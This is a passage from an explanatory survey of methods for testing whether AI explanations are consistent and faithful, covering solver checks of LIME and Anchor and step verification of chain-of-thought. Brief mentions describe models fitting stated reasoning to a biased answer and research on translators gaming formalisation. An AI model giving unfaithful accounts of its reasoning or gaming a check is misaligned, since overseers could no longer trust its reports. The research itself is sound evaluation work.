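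These rates aren't comparable with the earlier success rates. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged pairs by their answers and only then had a language model classify how the explanations differed, so they would miss contradictory explanations that came with compatible answers. They also asked fixed questions, while the earlier searches kept generating inputs that might provoke a contradiction. Their results show that more capable models can contradict themselves on ordinary questions that aren't meant to trick them.

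### Contradictions between rules

Rules can contradict each other even if each is accurate for the cases it came from. A method that explains a single prediction with a rule often looks only at similar cases. Suppose one applicant and all those similar to her have high incomes, and the rule "if the job is steady, approve" is accurate for all of them. Among poorer applicants, the rule "if income is low, refuse" is accurate. An applicant with a steady job and a low income meets the conditions of both rules, which give opposite results.

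*Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations* (Bobek and Mozolewski, 2026) measures how often this happens. The method takes the cases nearest to the one that a rule explains and counts how many meet each rule's conditions. Suppose six nearby applicants have steady jobs and five have low incomes, including two who have both. Two of the nine applicants who meet at least one rule's conditions then meet both, so the overlap is 2/9, or about 22%. In the benchmark tests, two rules that give different results count as contradictory if their overlap is at least 1%. Only real cases count, so a conflict over a combination of features that nobody has doesn't raise the score.

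An obvious repair is to narrow the job rule to "if the job is steady and income is high, approve". Bobek and Mozolewski automate such repairs by training a one-question decision tree on the disputed cases and adding its condition to the overly general rule. This reduced their contradiction score by an average of 10.58% across six standard datasets. The rules' accuracy barely changed, but Bobek and Mozolewski measured it against the correct labels rather than the model's predictions, so this result doesn't show that the narrowed rules still describe the model.

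Another test applied the method to a model that identifies what a coal-cutting machine is doing from its sensor readings, comparing the explanations with rules written by experts and changing only the explanations. The contradiction score fell by 69%, and the explanatory rules became more accurate. However, a rule that contradicts the experts may be a faithful explanation of a model that has learned something false. Changing the rule to agree with the experts would then hide the model's error.

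### Comparing scores and reasoning

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, propose that opposite predictions should not share an explanation. They trained five image classifiers on different parts of the same dataset and compared their heat maps, which show how much each part of an image influenced the prediction. If two classifiers disagree about an image, their heat maps should differ more than those of two classifiers that are both right. The researchers' consistency measure is 1 if a single cut-off on the difference between heat maps perfectly separates the pairs that disagree from the pairs that are both right, and 0 if no cut-off helps.

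Fel and colleagues compare heat maps from different models on the same image, rather than from one model on different images. They chose this because a panda's eyes may be in different places in two photographs, so the heat maps would differ even if the model used the same feature.

On a set of small photographs, a heat-map method called Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 with ordinary networks and 0.60 with networks designed so that small changes to the image can't change the output sharply. A low score can therefore reflect the model as well as the explanation method. The criterion is also debatable for heat maps, because they show which parts of an image a model used but not what it predicted. If one classifier predicted "panda" from the dark patches around an animal's eyes and another predicted "badger" from the same patches, identical heat maps would be correct for both.

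Measures of similarity may miss a model's conclusion even when its written reasoning includes it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* found that models' reasoning was nearly as similar for opposite answers as for matching ones. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw a document that wrongly called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. Under two different prompts, it recalled the same facts about Seki's comets and guitar teaching. In one response, it then suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and went along with the document. In the other, it rejected the document's claim. The two pieces of reasoning had a similarity of 0.916, where 1 is the maximum, even though they differed on the point that decided the answer.

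*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this kind of similarity measure can place contradictory claims close together. It instead uses a language model to estimate whether each claim entails the other:

d(c, c′) = 1 − ½ [ p(c ⇒ c′) + p(c′ ⇒ c) ]

Here c and c′ are two claims, and p(c ⇒ c′) is the estimated probability that c entails c′. "Ruth has a steady job" and "Ruth is in steady employment" entail each other, so their distance is close to 0. The distance is close to 1 for "Ruth has a steady job" and "Ruth has no steady job", which contradict each other, but also for "Ruth has a steady job" and "Ruth has a guarantor", which are compatible. The formula can be used to separate paraphrases from different claims, but a checker needs a further test to identify contradictions.

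*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the explanations of different inputs that have the same label. Its Explanation Stability Score is the average cosine similarity between the inputs' SHAP scores. Cosine similarity is 1 if two sets of scores have the same proportions and 0 if they have no overlap. The language model BERT scored 0.110 on sentences from film reviews, and 0.095 when the researchers replaced some words with synonyms.

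Low stability is not necessarily a flaw, because inputs with the same label can have little else in common. In the toy loan model, an applicant with a high income and a steady job but no guarantor gets SHAP scores of 1/2 for income, 1/2 for the job and 0 for the guarantor. An applicant with a guarantor instead of a steady job gets 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The model approves both and both explanations are correct, but their cosine similarity is only 0.5.

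The drop from 0.110 to 0.095 is also hard to interpret. The second figure compares the reworded sentences with each other, not with their originals, so it doesn't show how much the explanation of any one sentence changed. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the SHAP estimates affects the score too.

### When a changed explanation is right

A model may process two inputs differently even if they look almost identical to a person. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, make this objection to tests that replace a few words with synonyms and look for a change in the attribution scores. If the new words changed the model's reasoning, a faithful explanation should change as well. An unchanged prediction is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, because with two possible answers, even a model that reasoned at random would repeat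 its answer half the time.

Two explanations can differ without being inconsistent if they describe different facts. The original search rules this out by keeping the context (the premise) fixed and changing only the hypothesis.

A general claim can be tested without a fixed context. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says sparrows can fly because "all birds can fly", but answers "no" when asked whether penguins can. The researchers generated related questions and measured how often the model's answers matched what a reader would expect from its explanation. Llama 2 13B averaged 66.7% on four datasets, and training on consistent examples raised this to 73.3%. A mismatch doesn't show whether the explanation or the answer is wrong. In the bird example, the explanation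 is false and the answer about penguins is right, so a model could become more consistent by getting penguins wrong.

Researchers can also change the context by accident. In another of their tests, Yeh and colleagues removed an object from the image if the explanation mentioned it but the question and answer did not. A good explanation should then stop mentioning that object. But the researchers scored explanations partly by word overlap with reference explanations, so a model could lose points for describing the edited image correctly.

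Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem, because a model can give different explanations for two reasonable readings of a question without contradicting itself. When Arcuschin and colleagues improved their filter for ambiguous questions, the share of flagged pairs fell from 3.2–19.6%, depending on the model, to 0.04–13.5%. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are still ambiguous, which matters most for the models with the lowest rates.

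Even a real contradiction about fixed facts doesn't show that the explanations are unfaithful. As in the dog and Husky example, a model may work from different facts when the question changes, in this case because it recalls different ones. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this possibility for their own results. Among the eight models with enough flagged pairs to analyse, the facts changed but the argument didn't in a median of 52% of those pairs. The researchers suspect that the models picked facts to fit an answer they were already biased towards, but differences in recall could explain some of these cases. In a median of 18%, only the argument changed, which a difference in recall can't explain.

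## Testing feature explanations with logic solvers

The explanation "Approved because of her high income and steady job" might only mean that these two features counted in Ruth's favour. If it means that they were enough for approval, the model must approve everyone who has both. Even if a checker submitted a few hundred such applications and the model approved them all, it might still reject one that wasn't submitted. A logic solver, which is a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of formulas or proves that none exist, can settle the question for every possible applicant. To use one, the checker needs a complete description of the model, because query access is not enough.

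### Asking for a counterexample

A set of features S is sufficient for a model's prediction on an input v if this statement is true:

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for x, and xᵢ is the value of feature i. To test a claimed set, a checker looks for an input that makes the statement false:

1. Write the model as formulas that the solver can read.
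2. Fix the claimed features at the values they have in v.
3. Ask the solver for values of the other features that lead to a different prediction.

Any values the solver finds are a counterexample, and they refute the explanation. A proof that there are none confirms it.

The toy loan model is the formula approve = income AND (job OR guarantor). Ruth has all three. To test the explanation "income and job", the solver fixes both at "yes" and looks for a refusal. Only the guarantor can change, and the model approves with or without one, so the explanation passes. To test "income", the solver fixes only that feature and finds a counterexample, a high earner with neither a steady job nor a guarantor.

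The same test can produce an explanation from scratch. The solver starts with all of Ruth's features and tries to drop them one at a time, keeping a feature only if dropping it would allow a counterexample. Income has to stay. The job can be dropped, because income and a guarantor are sufficient, but then the guarantor has to stay. If the solver had tried to drop the guarantor first, the explanation would have been income and job instead.

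*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) applied this test to boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees. Its toy example classifies animals with seven trees, one per class, each of which checks one feature. The amphibian tree gives a score of 0.0079 to an animal without a tail and −0.0547 to an animal with one. Each branch becomes a formula, such as "if there is a tail, the amphibian score is −0.0547", and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

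The model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation was that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. The solver's counterexample was a toad, which also has none of these. Unlike the pit viper, a toad has no tail or venom, so its amphibian score (0.0079) is higher than its reptile score (−0.0445). The researchers then used the solver to repair the explanation. The new one, which has no counterexamples, is that the animal has a backbone and a tail but no feathers, milk, fins or legs.

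A confirmed explanation may not be faithful, because whether a set of features is sufficient depends only on the model's predictions, not on how the model reaches them.

### Limiting how far the input may change

The definition above covers every possible input, including inputs that are nothing like the original. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, also give a weaker, distance-restricted version, which considers only inputs within a chosen radius, ε:

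for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, and the distance from x to v is at most ε, then f(x) = f(v)

For yes-or-no features, the distance can simply be the number of features that change. Here is the test of "high income" as an explanation of Ruth's approval:

| Radius | Most that Ruth can lose | Model's prediction | Is "high income" sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | The job or the guarantor | Approve either way | Yes |
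| ε = 2 | The job and the guarantor | Refuse | No |

Both verdicts are correct, so a claim that a set is sufficient is incomplete without the radius.

An example from Izza and Marques-Silva shows the same effect with numbers. A model outputs 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. All three features of the input equal 1, so the model outputs 1. The distance is the sum of the changes to the features. With no limit on the distance, the only sufficient set contains all three features, but when the distance is limited to ε = 1, fixing x₁ is enough.

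Changes that add up to 0.5 or less cannot flip the output, so the empty set is sufficient up to a radius of ε = 0.5. Beyond that, lowering x₁ can flip the output, so the explanation must include x₁. With x₁ fixed at 1, the output flips only if x₂ + x₃ rises from 2 to more than 4, which takes a total change of more than 2. The explanation is therefore x₁ alone for 0.5 < ε ≤ 2, and all three features for larger ε.

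A set of features that is sufficient at one radius is also sufficient at any smaller radius, but may not be at a larger one. Whether a set is sufficient also depends on how distance is measured. In tests on images, researchers usually let all the free pixels change at once, each by up to ε. Text has no equally obvious measure of distance, so some researchers rate the strength of a change instead.

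### LIME and Anchor on five datasets

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues used their solver to check explanations from Anchor and LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's predictions near the input and scores each feature by its weight in that simple model. The researchers trained boosted trees on five datasets and explained the prediction for every distinct row. They set no radius, so the solver could use any combination of feature values.

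They called an explanation optimistic if it had a counterexample, pessimistic if it was sufficient but included at least one redundant feature, and realistic if it was sufficient and had no redundant features.

| Prediction task | LIME: optimistic | LIME: pessimistic | LIME: realistic | Anchor: optimistic | Anchor: pessimistic | Anchor: realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (adult) | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
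| Loan turning out bad (lending) | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Reoffending after prison (recidivism) | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Reoffending (compas) | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| Credit risk (german) | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

On the lending data, 97% of Anchor's explanations were realistic, but on the recidivism data, more than 99% had a counterexample. Much of this difference is probably due to the number of features needed to guarantee a prediction. On the lending data, Anchor's explanations averaged 1.3 features, and 1.4 after the solver repaired or shortened them. On the recidivism data, the average was 3.3 before correction and 6.0 after. Anchor's short rules seem to work when one or two features determine the prediction, but to omit necessary features when more are involved.

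The table is less useful for comparing LIME with Anchor because the two methods set the number of features differently. LIME requires this number as an input, and the researchers used the size of a minimal explanation they had already computed, whereas Anchor determined the number itself.

A single counterexample, however rare, makes an explanation optimistic. A rule that holds for 999 in 1,000 applicants gets the same label as one that holds for half, although Anchor is only designed to find rules that hold with high probability. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, cites research that estimated how likely such explanations are to be consistent with a different prediction, and reports that the likelihood was significant.

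### Ruling out impossible inputs

A solver that treats every combination of values as possible might refute an explanation with an impossible counterexample, such as a husband who has never married. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem by extracting rules from the data, such as "if the relationship is 'husband', the marital status is 'married'", and accepting a counterexample only if it obeyed them. The rules had no exceptions in the training data and were more than 99% accurate on average on held-out data.

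Suppose every high earner in the bank's records has a steady job, a guarantor or both. The only counterexample to the explanation "high income" is then a high earner with neither, and the bank has never seen such an applicant. Adding the pattern as a rule excludes this counterexample, so the explanation passes.

Yu and colleagues tested explanations of three types of model on 62 datasets, which they had made from 24 originals by dividing numerical features into intervals in different ways. The ranges below show the average share of correct explanations for each type of model, from lowest to highest:

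| Method | Correct without rules | Correct with rules |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6–38% | 31–61% |
| Anchor | 7–24% | 70–74% |
| SHAP | 49–73% | 92–95% |

Many of the earlier failures therefore depended on inputs that conflict with patterns in the data. But more than a quarter of Anchor's explanations failed even with the rules in place.

SHAP's high scores need some caution. The researchers turned its feature scores into a set by keeping every feature whose score favoured the prediction. Naming more features makes a set more likely to pass, and a set that contains every feature always passes. The researchers found that most of the correct explanations from all three methods included unnecessary features, often many.

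The rules also make minimal explanations shorter. For boosted trees on the adult data, the smallest sufficient sets averaged 5.0 features without the rules and 2.8 with them. But the shorter explanations are guaranteed to be sufficient only if the rules are true. If a high earner with no steady job and no guarantor applies, the bank's model will refuse the application, which shows that "high income" was not sufficient. Yu and colleagues' method can list the rules that an explanation relies on, so an expert can reject the doubtful ones.

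### Reaching larger neural networks

Neural networks are harder to check than small sets of trees. In a common design, each neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged if it is positive. The solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron, so in the worst case each extra neuron doubles the work. The simple procedure for finding a minimal explanation of an image also requires a separate check for every pixel.

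Recent methods save time by calculating ranges instead of working through every case. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small network takes the inputs 0, 1 and 1 and scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46. Suppose an explanation fixes the second and third inputs, while the first can take any value from 0 to 1. Carrying the lowest and highest possible values through the network gives a range of 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. Class 2's lowest possible score is above class 1's highest, so the network always picks class 2 and the explanation is sufficient.

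Their method first builds a smaller network by merging neurons that behave alike and widening the ranges to cover the resulting error. In a simplified version of the example, the smaller network gives ranges of 12 to 28 and 31 to 59. These don't overlap either, and the method guarantees that such a proof also holds for the original network. If the explanation fixes only the third input, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. These overlap, so the smaller network can't show whether the third input is sufficient by itself. Undoing part of the merging narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which no longer overlap, so the third input is sufficient.

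This approach cut the average time per explanation from 208 to 122 seconds on images of handwritten digits, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on traffic signs. Bassan and colleagues also checked explanations from Anchor. It took about a second or less per explanation, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for small colour photographs.

Dropping many pixels at once also saves time, but it isn't safe just because each pixel passes its own test. For example, Ruth can lose her job or her guarantor without being refused, but she can't lose both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates a limit on how much each pixel could help a competing class. It drops a group of pixels only if these limits add up to no more than the predicted class's guaranteed lead.

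On one traffic-sign network, with ε = 0.01, FAME took an average of 7.4 seconds and produced explanations of 322 pixels, compared with 185 seconds and 338 pixels for an earlier method, VeriX+. On another traffic-sign network, FAME was again faster, but its explanations were larger (333 pixels compared with 313). FAME uses conservative bounds, so it can keep pixels that aren't needed for the prediction. Removing them requires a slower, exact check, which brought the average time on the first network to 138 seconds.

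De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested networks of very different sizes. Here are their average times per explanation, with the radius for each test (the largest possible change to a pixel is 1):

| Neurons | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 seconds (ε = 0.1) | Not reported |
| 100 | 48 seconds (ε = 0.2) | 14 seconds (ε = 0.008) |
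| About 25,000 | 10 minutes (ε = 0.25) | 19 minutes (ε = 0.03) |
| About 230,000 | 74 minutes (ε = 0.25) | 109 minutes (ε = 0.06) |

The rows differ in radius as well as size, and the researchers used networks trained to resist small perturbations only for the two larger sizes. The times for the largest size are averages over just three images.

On the larger networks, the solver often runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample. De Palma and colleagues limited each check to 60 seconds. The usual procedure keeps a pixel in the explanation if the solver finds a counterexample or times out, without distinguishing the two cases. On the largest digit network, the procedure took about four hours and kept an average of 452 of the 784 pixels, all of them because the solver had timed out.

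De Palma and colleagues' procedure records unresolved pixels separately and lets them vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. It kept an average of 457 pixels, including 207 for which the solver found a counterexample and 249 that remained unresolved (figures are rounded). Fixing more than half of an image may guarantee the prediction, but it does little to explain why the network predicted a particular digit. De Palma and colleagues consider the pixels with counterexamples more informative. In one of their examples, these pixels cover a small part of the image and suggest how the digit could turn into another.

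The largest of these networks has 17 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. De Palma and colleagues call this small compared with the networks used in many real-world domains. Large language models have billions of parameters.

### Is sufficiency a fair test?

LIME and SHAP score features, but the highest-scoring features don't necessarily guarantee the prediction. The tester must turn the scores into a set of features, and the result depends on how they do it. Ruth's SHAP scores are 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for the job and the guarantor. Keeping only the top feature gives "income", which has a counterexample. Keeping every positive feature gives all three, which is sufficient but includes one more feature than needed. The first set would count as optimistic and the second as pessimistic even though the scores are correct, so a failed test refutes only the tester's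 way of turning scores into a set.

This defence works less well for Anchor. Marques-Silva quotes Anchor's definition of an explanation, under which "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". This is a claim of sufficiency, which a solver can check. However, under the same definition the rule holds "locally", so a counterexample close to the original input is stronger evidence against the rule than a distant one.

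Marques-Silva argues that Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, can mislead people as well. One of his examples amounts to a model with four switches, which outputs 1 if switch 4 is on and exactly two of the other three are on. With all four on, the output is 0. Having the first three on guarantees this output whether switch 4 is on or off, and switch 4 is not in any abductive explanation. Yet switch 4 has the largest Shapley value, at 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others.

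Marques-Silva takes this as evidence that Shapley values misrepresent which features matter. But switch 4 does matter across all possible settings, because the model never outputs 1 without it, and a Shapley value averages over those settings. The value is correct as an average, though it would mislead someone who wanted to know what determined the model's output in this particular case.

The other main objection is that a counterexample may be an input that could never occur. Marques-Silva acknowledges that the 2019 results assume every input is possible, and replies that the later results with background rules are less negative but still too poor for uses where trust matters. Some counterexamples are also realistic. For example, the toad that refuted Anchor's explanation was in the dataset.

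For images, a small radius keeps every counterexample close to the original but doesn't make it likely to occur. The solver may pick a combination of tiny changes to hundreds of pixels that a camera would almost never produce. Such a counterexample still matters if an attacker could make those changes on purpose. But someone who wants to know what usually drives the network's predictions would learn more from how often an explanation fails than from whether it can fail at all.

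## Translating written reasoning into logic and checking each step

The kind of solver that tests sets of features can also check a written argument once its sentences have been translated into formulas. A language model usually does this translation, which researchers call autoformalisation. The solver can then prove whether a step follows, whereas a judge that reads the argument can only give an opinion. But the proof applies to the formulas, so a mistake in translation can make it worthless as a check on the original argument.

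### VeriCoT, one step at a time

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, present a system that checks a finished chain of thought. VeriCoT keeps a list of established statements, which is empty at first, and handles each step of the reasoning as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, reusing the terms from earlier steps and adding new ones if necessary. If repeated attempts fail, VeriCoT labels the step "untranslatable".
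2. A solver tests whether the established statements contradict the formula. If they do, the label is "contradiction".
3. The solver tests whether the established statements entail the formula. If they do, the step passes and its formula joins the list.
4. If the formula is still open, a language model looks for extra premises in the source text or in common sense. VeriCoT discards any premise that conflicts with the list. If the remaining ones complete the proof, the step passes. Otherwise, the label is "ungrounded".

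For the second and third tests, the solver checks whether the formula can be true, and whether it can be false, when all the established statements are true. If the formula cannot be true, there is a contradiction. If it cannot be false, the established statements entail it. If it could be either, it is open.

Suppose the bank's file contains Ruth's application form and the rule "qualifies = income AND (job OR guarantor)". A model writes three steps about her:

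| Step | Formula | What the solver finds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruth has a high income and a steady job, so she qualifies." | income AND job AND qualifies | Open at first, but entailed once the form and the rule supply premises | Pass |
| "She has never missed a payment." | no missed payments | Open, and the file says nothing about payments | Ungrounded |
| "Therefore, she does not qualify." | NOT qualifies | The first step established that she qualifies | Contradiction |

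The second step might be true. "Ungrounded" only means that VeriCoT found nothing to support it.

Feng and colleagues seem to confuse the two labels in one of their examples. Charlie was born in 2005, and an added premise caps a person's age at the current year minus the birth year, so Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. Feng and colleagues write that the claim "at most 15" would contradict the premise. But an age of 14 would satisfy both, so the solver should leave the claim undecided.

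The label also depends on which premises are on the list. In a puzzle about animals, a model wrote that a mouse eats a tiger and that "no other eating relationships exist". The second claim is false because the rabbit eats the dog in the puzzle. But VeriCoT labelled it ungrounded, apparently because it had not added the fact about the rabbit to its list. The model's final answer was correct and did not depend on that claim.

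Extra premises can allow a flawed step to pass. If the language model added "people with steady jobs never miss payments" as a common-sense premise, nothing in Ruth's file would conflict with it, and the second step would pass. VeriCoT therefore has an optional check in which a judge assesses the premises. The judge accepted 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones, depending on the dataset. Leaving premises out isn't practical, because when Feng and colleagues turned off the part of the system that supplies them, no more than 3.3% of chains passed on any dataset.

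They tested the full system on ProofWriter (artificial puzzles made of facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SARA (questions about US tax law). A chain passes only if all its steps do. Precision here means the share of passing chains that reach the correct final answer, which differs from the precision of a detector that flags flaws. The last column follows from the published figures:

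| Dataset | Chains that pass | Correct answers among passing chains (precision) | Correct answers among failing chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

A pass is a useful sign of a correct answer on ProofWriter, but hardly on BioASQ, where only about 86 chains passed and a four-point gap could be due to chance. The share of chains with correct answers that failed ranged from about 44% on ProofWriter to more than 80% on SARA. Some of those chains probably contained real flaws, but the figures don't show how many because they measure only the final answers.

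### Checking while the model writes

VeriCoT checks reasoning after the model has finished, when an early mistake may already have spoiled everything that follows. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, instead check each step before the model writes the next one. The model has to divide each step into premises, background knowledge and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these parts, and a solver tests whether the conclusion follows. The step then gets a score:

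score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the question or from earlier conclusions, the background knowledge is acceptable, and none of these statements conflict, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the solver proves the conclusion and 0 if the solver refutes it or the translation fails. If the solver can neither prove nor refute the conclusion, verification takes a fixed value between 0 and 1. The weight λ sets how much fidelity and verification each count.

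A step must score at least 0.8, and the average so far must be at least 0.5. When a step fails, the model gets feedback and tries again. LogicTrack allows two retries and then keeps the highest-scoring candidate even if it failed, so a finished chain can still contain steps that the solver rejected.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight datasets, including ProofWriter, SARA and FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people. LogicTrack reduced the average share of unverified steps by 8 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 37% to 19%, and the share of questions with a correct answer and no unverified steps rose from 22% to 47%. But on SARA, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share of unverified steps rose from 55% to 68%. Hu and colleagues don't report precision in VeriCoT's sense.

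Some of the improvement is expected, because LogicTrack selects steps using much the same check that is later used to evaluate them. If a mistranslation makes a flawed step provable, LogicTrack keeps the step and counts it as verified. Final-answer accuracy, a more independent measure, rose by 0.2 to 7.8 points.

The solver may not account for most of the accuracy gain. On SARA, selecting steps by fidelity alone raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 60.3% to 71.0%. Adding the verification score raised it only to 73.2%, but cut the share of unverified steps from 37% to 11%.

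### Checking mathematics in Lean

Mathematics suits this approach because its claims are already close to formal statements. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) checks each step of a finished solution using Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. GPT-4o writes a Lean statement that would justify the step, and a second model makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. Lean rejects invalid proofs, so the second model cannot get a false statement accepted by writing a bad one.

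In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solution concludes that it originally cost $36. The Lean statement assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, and concludes that the original price is 36. The proof confirms the arithmetic, but it would not reveal a mistake in how the translator turned "60% off" into multiplying by 0.4.

Safe gives each step one of four labels: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved. Liu and colleagues ran it on solutions to 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 became valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 81.2% of these. However, GPT-4o-mini rated 18.6% of the statements as poor matches for their steps.

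Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps that the prover failed to prove. The first figure is the closest equivalent to VeriCoT's precision, but it counts single steps, and a solution that goes wrong near the end can contain many sound steps. A failed proof is also unreliable evidence of an error, so Safe doesn't reject a solution because of one. Instead, a small neural network takes the whole sequence of labels and scores the solution, and Safe combines this score with another model's score based on the text.

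Liu and colleagues used the combined score to choose the best of five solutions. A single solution from Llama 3.1 was correct on 49.1% of 500 MATH problems. Choosing by the Lean labels alone raised this to 55.1%, by the best text-reading model to 58.1%, and by the two combined to 60.0%. They also tested three other models and two other datasets, GSM8K (school mathematics) and CollegeMath. Safe beat every other method of choosing in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a few points or less.

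### When translation changes the meaning

A faulty formula can make the solver reject a good step or approve a bad one. Suppose a rule requires "a steady job or a guarantor", and the translator renders this as "one or the other, but not both". If Ruth has both, the solver would find a contradiction in "Ruth qualifies" and a valid proof of "Ruth does not qualify".

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, measure how often translators make such mistakes. They call a translation faithful if it keeps the meaning of the original, which differs from an explanation's faithfulness to the model's computation. They distinguish three kinds of error: error induction, where a valid step becomes a false statement; silent correction, where an invalid step becomes a true one; and semantic drift, which covers other changes of meaning.

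Their test needs no human translations to compare against:

1. Take a step from a solution that human experts found to be free of errors.
2. Have a language model make a small change that turns the step into an invalid one.
3. Give the translator both versions.
4. Have a prover try to prove each translation and also its negation.

An accurate translator should turn the original into a provable statement and the altered version into a refutable one. If the prover refutes the translation of the original, the translator has introduced an error. If it proves the translation of the altered version, the translator has silently corrected an error. If the prover can neither prove nor refute a translation, the result doesn't count against the translator.

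Cornish and colleagues applied this to 12,784 pairs of steps and eight translators. Four were small models trained to write Lean, and four were general-purpose models. Here are some of the translations that went wrong:

| Step | Translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 (false) | 2 × 54 = 108 | Proved, because the translator fixed the mistake |
| The line segment is 12 units long (false, the length is 13) | 12 = 12 | Proved, because nothing about the line segment is left |
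| If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (false, it is 45) | The same claim, but x must be a whole number | Proved, because no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5 and anything follows from an impossible premise |
| a³ + b³ + c³ = 3 for the three roots of a certain equation (true) | The same claim for any three complex numbers whose product is 1 | Refuted by 1, −1 and −1 |

All four specialised translators often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of them at translating valid steps, did so most often on the three harder datasets. Cornish and colleagues suggest this is a side effect of training translators to produce provable statements. Such training may help with proving theorems, but a translator that corrects errors is poorly suited to detecting them.

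The general-purpose models corrected errors less often. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better overall than every specialised translator on every dataset. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialised training, because these two models are much larger and their prompt included examples of false statements translated as written and an instruction not to correct mistakes.

The overall score is a lower bound on the share of inputs that a translator gets wrong:

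lower bound = ½ × (share of valid steps refuted) + ½ × (share of altered steps proved) + (share of all translations that fail)

Suppose a test has equal numbers of valid steps and steps altered to be invalid. The prover refutes 4% of the valid steps as translated and proves 30% of the altered ones, and another 10% of all translations don't produce usable Lean. Then at least 2% + 15% + 10% = 27% of the translations are faulty. The true share could be much higher, because the test doesn't detect semantic drift. For example, a translator that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

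The result also depends on how the researchers alter the steps. When they used simple automatic edits, such as changing a number, instead of a language model's subtler changes, the share of Goedel's altered steps that the prover proved rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder datasets. The researchers think cruder errors are easier for a strong translator to notice and fix. Some of the rise may also come from automatic edits that leave a statement true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd". The language model's changes were more dependable, as three judges found on average that 97.8% of them worked as intended.

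Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, looked directly for changes of meaning and report them in 19% of a leading translator's outputs on graduate-level analysis. Most of the cases they studied involved a missing premise, an altered conclusion, a changed type of number, or a swap in the order of "every" and "some". Such a swap could turn "every applicant has a guarantor" into "one person is the guarantor for every applicant".

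Even reference translations are unreliable. *Ground False*, an audit of 367 statements from the mathematics benchmark ProofNet, found that 28% were false and another 27% did not match the original text. An evaluator who compares new translations with these references could mark correct ones as wrong.

A translator might also deliberately distort a problem to make it easier to prove. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems and found no evidence of systematic gaming when the models wrote the translation and the proof together. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled as valid Lean code, but this does not establish that the translations were accurate.

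Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett's *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* checks a translation by turning the formula back into ordinary language, translating that into a second formula, and testing whether the two formulas are equivalent. A disagreement reveals an error somewhere in the process, but agreement is weaker evidence that the translation is correct. Suppose the first formula wrongly adds "but not both" to "a steady job or a guarantor". An accurate translation back will include the added words, so the second formula will match the first and repeat its error.

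### Why a failed proof does not refute a step

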